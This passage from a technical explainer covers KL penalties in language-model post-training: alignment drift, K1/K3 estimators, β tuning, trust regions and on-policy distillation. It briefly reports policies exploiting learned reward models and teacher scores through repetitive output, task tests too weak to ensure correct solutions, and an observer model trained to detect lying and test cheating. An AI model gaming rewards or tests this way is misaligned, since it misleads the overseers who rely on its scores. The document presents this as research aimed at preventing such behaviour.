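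*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how training four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code changed 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and agreement with users' mistaken opinions. SFT moved the scores up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reward training by 1.53. The reward training included a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

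They then tried three penalty strengths during SFT on two 3-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the number of scores that clearly moved by more than five points.

| β | Average change in scores (points) | Scores that clearly changed, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift but preserved behaviour less well than reward training did. About half of the changes from plain SFT were improvements, and the penalty reversed some of them. Elcock and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so small differences between rows may be noise.

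A model can also drift less because it learns less. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a strong penalty nearly eliminated both forgetting and learning. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the model learned slightly more than with standard fine-tuning and still forgot substantially less. The best results came from combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in text similar to the model's earlier training data.

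The penalty doesn't always prevent forgetting. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned chat models on new documents. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on mathematics, and adding a KL penalty left the losses about the same. This may be because a penalty computed on news articles constrains how the model continues news articles, not how it solves equations. Their method trains the model to predict a sentence without its context as well as a frozen copy does with the context. This kept both losses below five points.

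Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, leave the loss alone and select training examples that should cause little unwanted drift. The developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set of gold examples, and a set of reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the direction in which the parameters should move to improve performance on the gold examples.
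2. Estimate how much a small parameter change d would alter answers to the reference prompts. The KL divergence is approximately ½ · dᵀFd, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) records how sensitive those answers are to each direction of change.
3. Find the update that helps the gold task most within a chosen drift budget.
4. Select the examples whose combined effect comes closest to that update, and run ordinary SFT on them.

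Jung and colleagues report competitive gains with less damage to the specified behaviours in tests on code, medical questions, emotional support and instruction following. The ticket company could use their method to choose among its 50,000 silver summaries, but it would need some gold summaries besides those reserved for testing.

### Equal performance with less drift

Some of the drift in reward training may be unnecessary. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) let a copy of the policy drift, then transfer only part of the change back. They train the copy on a fixed batch of answers for dozens of steps, with only a weak constraint. They then use the log-ratio of the copy's probability to the original's as the reward for each token in those answers, and train the original policy on these rewards with a limit on how far it can move.

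In mathematics, the resulting policy performed as well as the drifted copy or better, with a substantially smaller KL divergence. Tightening the KL constraint on the first stage had only lowered the best performance that stage could reach. This is good evidence that two policies can perform equally well at very different distances from the starting model. It doesn't establish that the closer policy forgets less, because the experiments cover mathematical reasoning and training efficiency, not unrelated skills.

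### Where a small KL divergence is not enough

A KL penalty normally covers only the prompts used in training. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) points out that the penalty therefore cannot guarantee that the model keeps its broader knowledge. If the ticket model trains only on tickets, it could lose its ability to refuse harmful requests without any change in the measured divergence.

Even if the prompts include harmful requests, the average KL can stay small while the model's behavior on those requests changes a lot. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful and the model's refusal rate on them falls from 99% to 50%. If only the choice between refusing and answering changes, KL(π||ρ) on those prompts is about 1.61 nats, but they add only 0.016 nats to the average over all prompts. Jung and colleagues give a general bound in which the average probability of an unwanted output can rise by at most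 √(D/2), where D is the average KL(ρ||π) on the reference prompts. With D = 0.02, the bound allows a rise of up to ten percentage points.

The link between divergence and forgetting is also weaker in some experiments than in *RL's Razor*; Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. Reward training on arithmetic puzzles moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 70.6 in KL without any loss on other tasks. SFT on its own answers to general-knowledge questions moved the same model by only 39.3, but it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. These two divergences are hard to compare because they come from different tasks, and longer answers usually produce a larger divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that output divergence does not fully predict forgetting. It found that reward training preserved more of a model's internal circuits than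 SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

Kumar and colleagues found that the ordinary KL penalty did not prevent severe losses in models that read images. With every existing method they tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty, the models lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Their alternative is to run the frozen reference model once on sequences of random tokens, store its predictions, and penalise the policy if its own predictions on those sequences change. This kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1% across three training domains and three model sizes. The benefit was smaller for text-only models, which forgot little even without it. Their theory implies that random tokens cannot fully protect skills closely related to the new task, and that protecting those skills requires real examples.

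A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model also cannot protect a skill that the reference model never had. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines abilities that a model gains and then loses during reward training. In mathematics, KL penalties with β = 0.001 and 0.01 limited the gains and still allowed more lasting losses than replaying the model's earlier successful answers. In coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited further improvement. To keep newly learned skills, developers can save successful answers during training and mix them back in, or use on-policy distillation to recover what the model has lost.

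## How is the penalty computed and set in practice?

Training software estimates the KL penalty from answers sampled from the current policy, because summing over every possible answer is infeasible. The choice of estimator, and where it enters the calculation, can determine whether training is stable. Developers who keep the penalty now tend to fix its coefficient, β, at a small value such as 0.01. Others drop the penalty and instead limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the answers.

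### Estimating KL from sampled answers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token summaries, too many to sum over exactly. Software instead samples answers from the policy and averages the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The estimate from a single answer can be far off, and even negative.

This estimate has the name K1. A common alternative, K3, comes from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. Let r be a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy (in earlier sections, r stood for the reward). Then

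K1 = −ln r,

K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Suppose the ticket model can continue "Customer wants a" with three tokens:

| Token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| "replacement" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| "reply" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.49 | 0.10 |

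Both estimates average 0.12 nats, the true KL divergence at this position. The average of r under the policy is always 1, because Σ π · (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1. Adding r − 1 therefore doesn't change the average, and in this example it cancels most of the noise. K3 is also never negative.

K3 has high variance when the policy assigns a very low probability to a token that is fairly likely under the reference model. With a policy probability of 0.001 and a reference probability of 0.2, r is 200 and K3 is about 194, while K1 is −5.3. The policy rarely samples such a token, but a single one can dominate the batch's KL estimate.

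A trainer can also compute the KL divergence exactly at each position of a sampled text by summing over the vocabulary. This removes the noise from sampling each token, but the text before it is still a sample. The trainer in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) does this on a fixed set of sampled turns after every update, to check how far the policy has moved since the current phase of training began.

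### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, each answer's reward falls by β times the estimate, which is treated as a constant when computing gradients. If it goes in the loss, it is a separate term that the software differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters. Early systems trained with PPO put the estimate in the reward, and GRPO popularized putting it in the loss.

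The two placements give different updates. A small change in the parameters changes the estimate k for each answer, and it also changes how often the policy writes each answer. The gradient of the average estimate therefore has two parts:

∇ E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ ln π(y)],

where E is the average over the policy's answers. Putting the estimate in the loss computes only E[∇k], and putting it in the reward computes only E[k · ∇ ln π(y)]. Either can therefore be wrong even though k itself is right on average.

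For K1, E[∇k] is the average of ∇ ln π, which equals Σ π · (∇π/π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the full KL gradient. If K1 is in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

With K3 in the loss, the expected gradient at each token is the average of −r · ∇ ln π. Since π · r = ρ, this equals −Σ ρ · ∇ ln π, which is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(ρ||π). The update therefore pulls the policy back toward the reference model, as SFT on tokens drawn from that model would. This still anchors the policy, but the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty no longer describes where training should end.

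Using K3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference model. This happens, for example, when the reference model gives "refund" and "replacement" a probability of 0.5 each and the policy has drifted to 0.1 and 0.9.

| Token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| "replacement" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

With K1 in the reward, "refund" gains 1.61β and "replacement" loses 0.59β, so the policy moves back towards an even split. With K3, "refund" loses 2.39β and "replacement" loses only 0.14β, so training makes "refund" even rarer, although the penalty is supposed to make it more common.

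### Testing the four configurations

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations. The researchers started with a tiny model of binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient. K1 in the reward had little bias, and K3 in the reward had the most.

They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using each model's starting version as its reference. The policy wrote five answers per problem, and a program checked them. Every update used fresh answers. They tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

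| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss destabilised the Llama model at every β except 0.1. The Qwen runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the derivation predicts.

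Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. K1 in the reward did better on every task. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

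These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 47.6% would count as a 19% gain. One model gained more on science and the other more on mathematics, so the results don't show that a correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain.

Part of the advantage of K1 in the reward may arise because it constrains the policy less. With K3 in the loss, the forward KL divergence from the starting model stayed lower, and a larger β lowered the scores in both configurations. If K1 in the reward constrains the policy less at the same β, that alone should raise its score. Comparing runs that ended equally far from the reference model would separate this effect from any other advantage of K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues write that their measurements of divergence and entropy do not directly explain the difference.

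A further test used the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient with K1 or K3. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, the Qwen model did best on mathematics with K1 in the reward and best on science with K3 in both places. Every configuration with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone.

A penalty may not help when the reward is an exact check. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. Their experiments are more useful to developers who have already decided to use a penalty and need to configure it. The paper lists the settings for using K1 in the reward in the training libraries veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

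### Training on slightly old answers

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating answers while others update the policy. This avoids idle hardware, but the answers come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. As a result, none of the four configurations gives the exact gradient for whole answers.

Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The degree of asynchrony was 5, 10 or 20, and β was only 0.005. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty. The other two configurations were also unstable here. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test.

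### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work on GPT-2 did not use a fixed β. As Lambert describes it, they chose a target for the KL divergence, and a controller adjusted β to reach it:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 adjustments. If the policy is at 5.7 nats, β falls by 0.5%. Runs with different random seeds end up at the same distance from the reference model, which makes them easier to compare. The developer still has to choose the target, which, like choosing β, requires a measure of true quality.

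Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its version of the controller. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, applies the penalty in the loss, with a fixed β of 0.05.

A value of β that works in one recipe may be wrong for another, partly because recipes scale rewards differently. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers and divides by their standard deviation, σ. If the software adds the penalty after this division, the effective coefficient on the original reward scale is β · σ. With β = 0.01 and rewards of 0 or 1, σ is 0.5 when half the answers to a prompt are correct, so the effective coefficient is 0.005. When 1 in 32 is correct, σ is about 0.17 and the coefficient is about 0.0017, so the penalty is weaker relative to the reward on prompts where success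 is rare.

The total penalty also grows with response length. If a policy drifts from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token, the drift adds up to 1 nat over a 50-token summary and 100 nats over a 5,000-token derivation. With β = 0.01 in the reward, the summary loses 0.01 and the derivation loses 1, which is as large as the whole reward for a correct answer.

### Two recipes with β = 0.01

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a KL penalty in two training runs. The first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity. The second trained another copy of the Qwen model to write answers that the judge approves of, with a reward equal to the judge's log-probability of "Yes" minus its log-probability of "No". The risk of exploitation is greatest with this kind of reward, because it has no fixed upper limit and comes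 from a learned model.

For the judge, the best of five values of β between 0.001 and 0.3 was 0.01. For the policy, 0.01 also worked better than 0.05, the only other value tried, so a still smaller β might have done better. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with a conventional reward model raised it only to 47.5, but that comparison is between rewards and does not measure the penalty's effect.

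*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe for detecting misbehaviour such as lying and cheating on tests. The recipe closely follows the two stages of the ticket model. The developers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its ordinary role as an assistant.

The developers first used SFT to train the observer on tens of thousands of silver labels written by Claude Haiku 4.5. They then ran GRPO for 193 steps, rewarding predictions that matched the assistant's actual behaviour, with a KL penalty of 0.01 towards the final SFT checkpoint. This stage taught the observer to reason before answering. Its average score with reasoning rose from 0.719 to 0.823, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it still scored higher when it answered immediately (0.907).

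The developers used the original Qwen model as a second anchor, alongside the SFT checkpoint. The observer and the assistant share weights, so training one could change the other, and a penalty on the observer's answers alone would not have covered what the assistant writes. The developers therefore alternated this training with on-policy distillation from that Qwen model on ordinary prompts.

### Why GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Tmax have no KL penalty

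The strongest argument for the penalty is that a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward. That argument is weaker when a program checks the result. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* (2026) gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1 on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. The developers started from an existing algorithm with a KL term and removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement".

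GLM-5 has other safeguards. A later training stage, which covers writing and conversation, combines fixed rules, reward models and judging models, because a policy can exploit reward models more easily than the other two. This stage also uses answers by human experts as examples of good style. Training ends with on-policy distillation from earlier checkpoints to recover skills lost during training.

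In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete command-line tasks, with a reward based on tests of the finished work. Their 9-billion-parameter model, which started from Qwen 3.5, rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0.

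Automatic tests are not always reliable either. A judging model classified 76.4% of the original Tmax tasks as having tests too weak to ensure a correct solution, and 10.9% as revealing the answer at the start. Ivison and colleagues had the same model repair the faulty tasks before training. A developer who drops the penalty because rewards are "verifiable" should check the tests as carefully.

Another reason to leave out the penalty is that the reference model takes up memory and has to process every answer. Shah and colleagues note that some developers omit the penalty partly to save that memory. According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes have no reference policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at one byte per parameter, a frozen copy would fill 35 graphics cards with 80 GB each. For a 1-billion-parameter student, a copy at two bytes per parameter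 takes only 2 GB.

Lambert also argues that drift from the sampling policy, the one that chooses the agent's actions, has become a more urgent problem than drift from the starting model. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and small differences between the sampling policy and the policy being trained build up over those turns. In the Tmax experiments, instability grew when the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below five.

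These reasons apply only weakly to the ticket model. It writes a summary in one turn, its reward comes from a judge it can fool, and its reference model takes little compute to run. Its developer has good reason to keep the penalty, even if the largest laboratories train their agents differently.

### Limiting distance from the sampling policy

A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that generated the current answers. Over thousands of updates, the policy can still move very far from where it started. The KL penalty restricts the policy's total distance from the reference model.

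The idea is older than language-model training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, an algorithm called TRPO maximises expected improvement subject to

average KL(old policy || new policy) ≤ δ.

PPO replaces this constraint with a simpler rule on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, for example, the range is 0.8 to 1.28. Once the ratio for a token in a good answer passes the upper limit, the update stops raising that token's probability. The rule covers only sampled tokens, and PPO can still fail if the rewards have the wrong scale or the software reuses old answers too many times.

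If a token in a bad answer has become three times as probable since the policy wrote it, PPO's rule does not limit the push to make it less probable, and that push can be very large. When training agents, GLM-5's developers prevent this by ignoring any token whose ratio is outside the range in either direction. Lambert reports that Kimi's recipe also ignores tokens outside an interval, defined on the logarithm of the ratio.

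Ratios can be misleading for rare tokens. DPPO, the algorithm behind Tmax, instead estimates the total variation distance, which for a single token against all others is just the difference between its two probabilities. Tmax sets the limit at 0.1. The two rules can disagree:

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Within 0.8–1.28? | Difference | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
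| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.00 | No | 0.002 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.15 | No |

In the top row, the policy has barely changed. In the bottom row, the chance of writing some other token has risen from 5% to 20%, but the ratio stays within PPO's range. *Tev* (2026), another recipe for agents, also uses DPPO with a limit of 0.1 and no KL penalty.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The two policies can differ even when they have the same weights. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the programs round numbers differently. GLM-5's reasoning stage therefore compares each token's probability in the two programs. If one probability is more than twice the other, the token has no effect on the update.

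Fixing the software can matter as much as changing the algorithm. GLM-5 selects which earlier parts of a text to attend to. A fast but non-deterministic version of that selection made performance drop sharply after a few steps, and a slower deterministic version solved the problem. Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch in Tmax by computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision.

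During GLM-5's asynchronous training, an agent may receive new weights several times while it works on one task, so different parts of an answer can come from different versions of the model. Recomputing the original probabilities would require storing a long history of checkpoints, so the developers record each token's probability as the agent generates it. They discard an answer if the oldest version used to generate it is too far out of date.

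A close match to the sampling policy does not guarantee good learning. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares four methods for asynchronous training on a web-research benchmark. Two of them, ENTR and M2PO, ended with the same KL divergence from the sampling policy, about 0.0033, but ENTR reached a reward of 0.337, while the other three methods reached between 0.275 and 0.30.

Trust regions can also fail when other settings are aggressive. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO and a limit of 0.15. In the first run, the developers made an average of 19 updates before collecting new answers, at a learning rate 15 times that of Tev. After update 213, the policy moved too far from the version that had written the answers, and the reward later collapsed. The same thing happened in another run after update 179. The developers relied on early stopping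 instead, keeping the checkpoints from before the collapses.

### Using both

A recipe can use both a trust region and a reference model. *CoTrace* (2026) uses the core of the Tmax algorithm but restores a KL penalty, with β = 0.01. It alternates between training an agent and improving the harness, the software that gives the agent its tools and instructions. Each training stage is limited to 2,304 task attempts, with eight per task compared with 32 in Tmax. The developers added the penalty to steady updates based on so little data, before the new checkpoint helps shape the next harness. A student with only a few hundred prompts for reward training is similarly short of data.

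The reference model can also change during training. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, the penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of each training phase, so the reference is updated much as it is with the resets described earlier. This lets the policy move further than a fixed reference would, but the penalty no longer ties it directly to the SFT checkpoint.

Even without a penalty, developers can measure the KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0. Over about a million answers, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy. A very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, so it is worth measuring as a warning sign.

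## What changes when the KL term points at the teacher instead?

The KL term becomes the training signal instead of a restraint. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on answers it generates itself, mistakes included, and each update lowers the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher. This requires no task reward and can take much less compute than reward training, but the student can exploit the teacher's scores just as it can exploit a reward model's.

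### How small errors accumulate

In SFT on silver summaries, every training token follows words the teacher wrote. Suppose the student begins "Customer was charged late" when the ticket says "twice". The teacher never made that mistake, so no training example shows how to recover from it. The student's next words become less reliable, and each one can take it further from its training data.

Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token. The table compares a student that never recovers with one that recovers after ten tokens.

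| Answer length (tokens) | Chance of no mistake | Tokens off track, no recovery | Tokens off track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 1.3 | about 0.5 |
| 500 | 61% | 107 | about 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 4,008 | about 50 |

Going from 50 to 500 tokens multiplies the damage by about ten if the model recovers from its mistakes and by 85 if it doesn't. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the general result from imitation learning that, with an error rate of ε and T steps, the worst-case cumulative error grows in proportion to εT². Training on the states the learner reaches improves this bound, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

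Real students sometimes recover from errors, so the worst case overstates the problem. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured the extra error that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student accumulated as it generated text. The error kept growing with length under ordinary distillation, but under on-policy distillation it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. The argument therefore matters more for long derivations than for a 50-token ticket summary.

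### The algorithm

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025, describes four steps:

1. Load the teacher, which stays frozen.
2. Have the student write answers to a batch of prompts, and record the probability it gave each token.
3. Run the teacher over the same answers to get its probability for each of those tokens.
4. Give each token the score ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability), and update the student with an ordinary reinforcement learning step.

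For the faulty ticket summary, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charged" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| "late" | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| "in" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The penalty falls on the word where the summary went wrong, whereas a task reward would give the whole summary one score. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

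The score, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Each token's score leaves out that token's effect on later ones. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and saw no improvement.

### The same machinery with a different reference model

When the K1 estimate is included in the reward, ordinary reward training scores an answer as its task reward minus β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. This becomes the score in step 4 if the teacher replaces the reference model, the task reward is set to zero, and β is set to 1. Thinking Machines calls the switch a "one-line change" to software that already has a KL penalty.

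Tang (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, makes this change in NovaSky's training library by setting the reference model to Qwen3-32B, which serves as the teacher. The policy is the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. A short function replaces the rewards with the negative log-ratios, and another turns off the usual processing of rewards into advantages.

The two uses of KL still have very different effects:

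| | KL towards the reference model | KL towards the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The student's earlier self | A model with abilities the student lacks |
| Divergence at the start | Zero | Usually large |
| Divergence during training | Usually rises | Should fall |
| Optimum without a task reward | No change | A copy of the teacher |
| Faults it preserves or adds | The student's own | The teacher's |

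In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reward training had improved at mathematics and distilled it, with no reward, from its own checkpoint from before that training. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as that checkpoint pulled the student down to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation copies the teacher's way of answering, which may not help the student even when the teacher has a higher benchmark score.

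Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, connect the two uses algebraically. Let τ be the teacher's distribution, ρ the reference model's and π the student's. Then

ln τ − ln π = ln( τ / ρ ) − ln( π / ρ ).

On-policy distillation is therefore reward training with a reward of ln(τ/ρ) and an ordinary KL penalty at β = 1. The formula for the best policy then gives ρ · exp( ln(τ/ρ) ) = τ, as expected.

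This form also allows the reward to have a weight λ, which makes the optimum proportional to ρ · (τ/ρ)^λ. Suppose the reference model gives "twice" a probability of 0.4, the teacher gives it 0.8, and only one other token is possible. At λ = 0.5 the optimum is 0.62, between the two models' probabilities, and at λ = 1.25 it is 0.86, above the teacher's. Yang and colleagues used λ above 1 to merge several specialist models back into the model they came from. This was the only method they tested whose student consistently beat all the specialists. Going beyond the teacher helps only if the teacher differs from the reference model mainly by being better, which is plausible when reward training produced the difference.

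### Forward or reverse KL?

SFT on a teacher's text minimises the forward KL, which Gu and colleagues argue works poorly for small students. Suppose the teacher writes "double charge" for half of a set of similar tickets and "late refund" for the rest, and the student is too limited to make its second word depend on its first. Minimising the forward KL gives each word a probability of one half, so half of the student's output is "double refund" or "late charge", which the teacher never writes. Reverse KL penalises those outputs infinitely, so the student learns to write only one of the teacher's two phrases.

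*MiniLLM* trained students to minimise the reverse KL to the teacher over whole answers. GPT-4 graded responses to a set of written instructions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained this way scored 76.4, one trained on the teacher's text scored 73.6, and the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.0.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the *MiniLLM* student also learned from its own text. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) separates them with generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which has one setting for the share of training text that the student writes and another for the divergence. The student can write the text while the loss is still a forward KL, computed from the teacher's full distribution at each position.

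The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 to 800 million. When the student wrote the training text, the gain from distillation was 2.1 times as large as with earlier methods for summaries, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for school mathematics. On news summaries, the smallest student trained this way on 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, and beat standard distillation on the full dataset.

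The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well on mathematics, but reverse KL did much better on general instructions. Reverse KL also gave less varied output. So the source of the text had a more consistent effect than the direction of the KL.

### Mathematics at a fraction of the cost

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The table compares this with other ways of improving an SFT model, including results that Thinking Machines took from the Qwen team's technical report.

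| Added training | AIME 2024 before | After | Cost of the added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT, to 2 million prompts | 60% | About 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ operations |
| On-policy distillation | 60% | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Reward training (Qwen team) | 55.0% | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| On-policy distillation (Qwen team) | 55.0% | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU-hours |

On-policy distillation took about a ninth as much compute as more SFT would have, or a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write the SFT answers. These ratios are rough because nobody ran the longer SFT. Thinking Machines extrapolated from the trend over the first 400,000 prompts. The compute figures assume Qwen3-32B was the teacher, but the reported run used Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, which worked slightly better.

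A more direct test started from Qwen3-8B-Base without SFT. Thinking Machines improved the model with reward training, then distilled the result back into the original base model. Distillation reached the same level in under ten steps, compared with 70 for reward training, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Training on a single prompt, for 20 steps with 256 answers each, was enough for the student to roughly match the teacher on AIME 2024. Reward training was still needed to produce the teacher, because distillation copies skills that some model already has rather than finding new ones.

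Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, likewise found no new abilities in their two successful runs. With one teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when they drew up to 1,024 answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student had solved. Training had made correct answers more frequent on problems the original student could already solve.

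### An assistant that lost its manners and got them back

The second Thinking Machines experiment is about forgetting. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them and measured how well the model knew them and how well it followed instructions.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
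| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to general prompts, and they did not fully preserve instruction-following in any proportion. For the last row, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, and the student answered general chat prompts. The student's instruction-following almost recovered, and its knowledge of the documents rose slightly.

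As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher here was an earlier version of the student, but this time the student kept its new knowledge. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues distilled on mathematics, the subject the student had improved in, while Thinking Machines used chat prompts unrelated to the documents. A developer who uses an old checkpoint to restore lost behaviour should therefore choose prompts that exercise that behaviour and not the newly learned task.

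### Exploiting the teacher

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour, but the teacher can also assign high probability to bad text. Gu and colleagues had already seen small students learn to repeat phrases that the teacher scored highly. They reduced the problem by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the sampling at a weight of 20%.

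Cui and colleagues reproduced a more severe case, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The loss fell smoothly throughout training, so the problem was not visible in the training curves.

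Before any training, the teacher gave its highest average scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers, probably because repetition is easy to predict. After "refund refund refund", both models give another "refund" a similarly high probability, so the penalty almost vanishes. A weak penalty towards the initial student (coefficient 0.001) did not prevent the collapse. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, and starting from an SFT student raised it to 16.4%.

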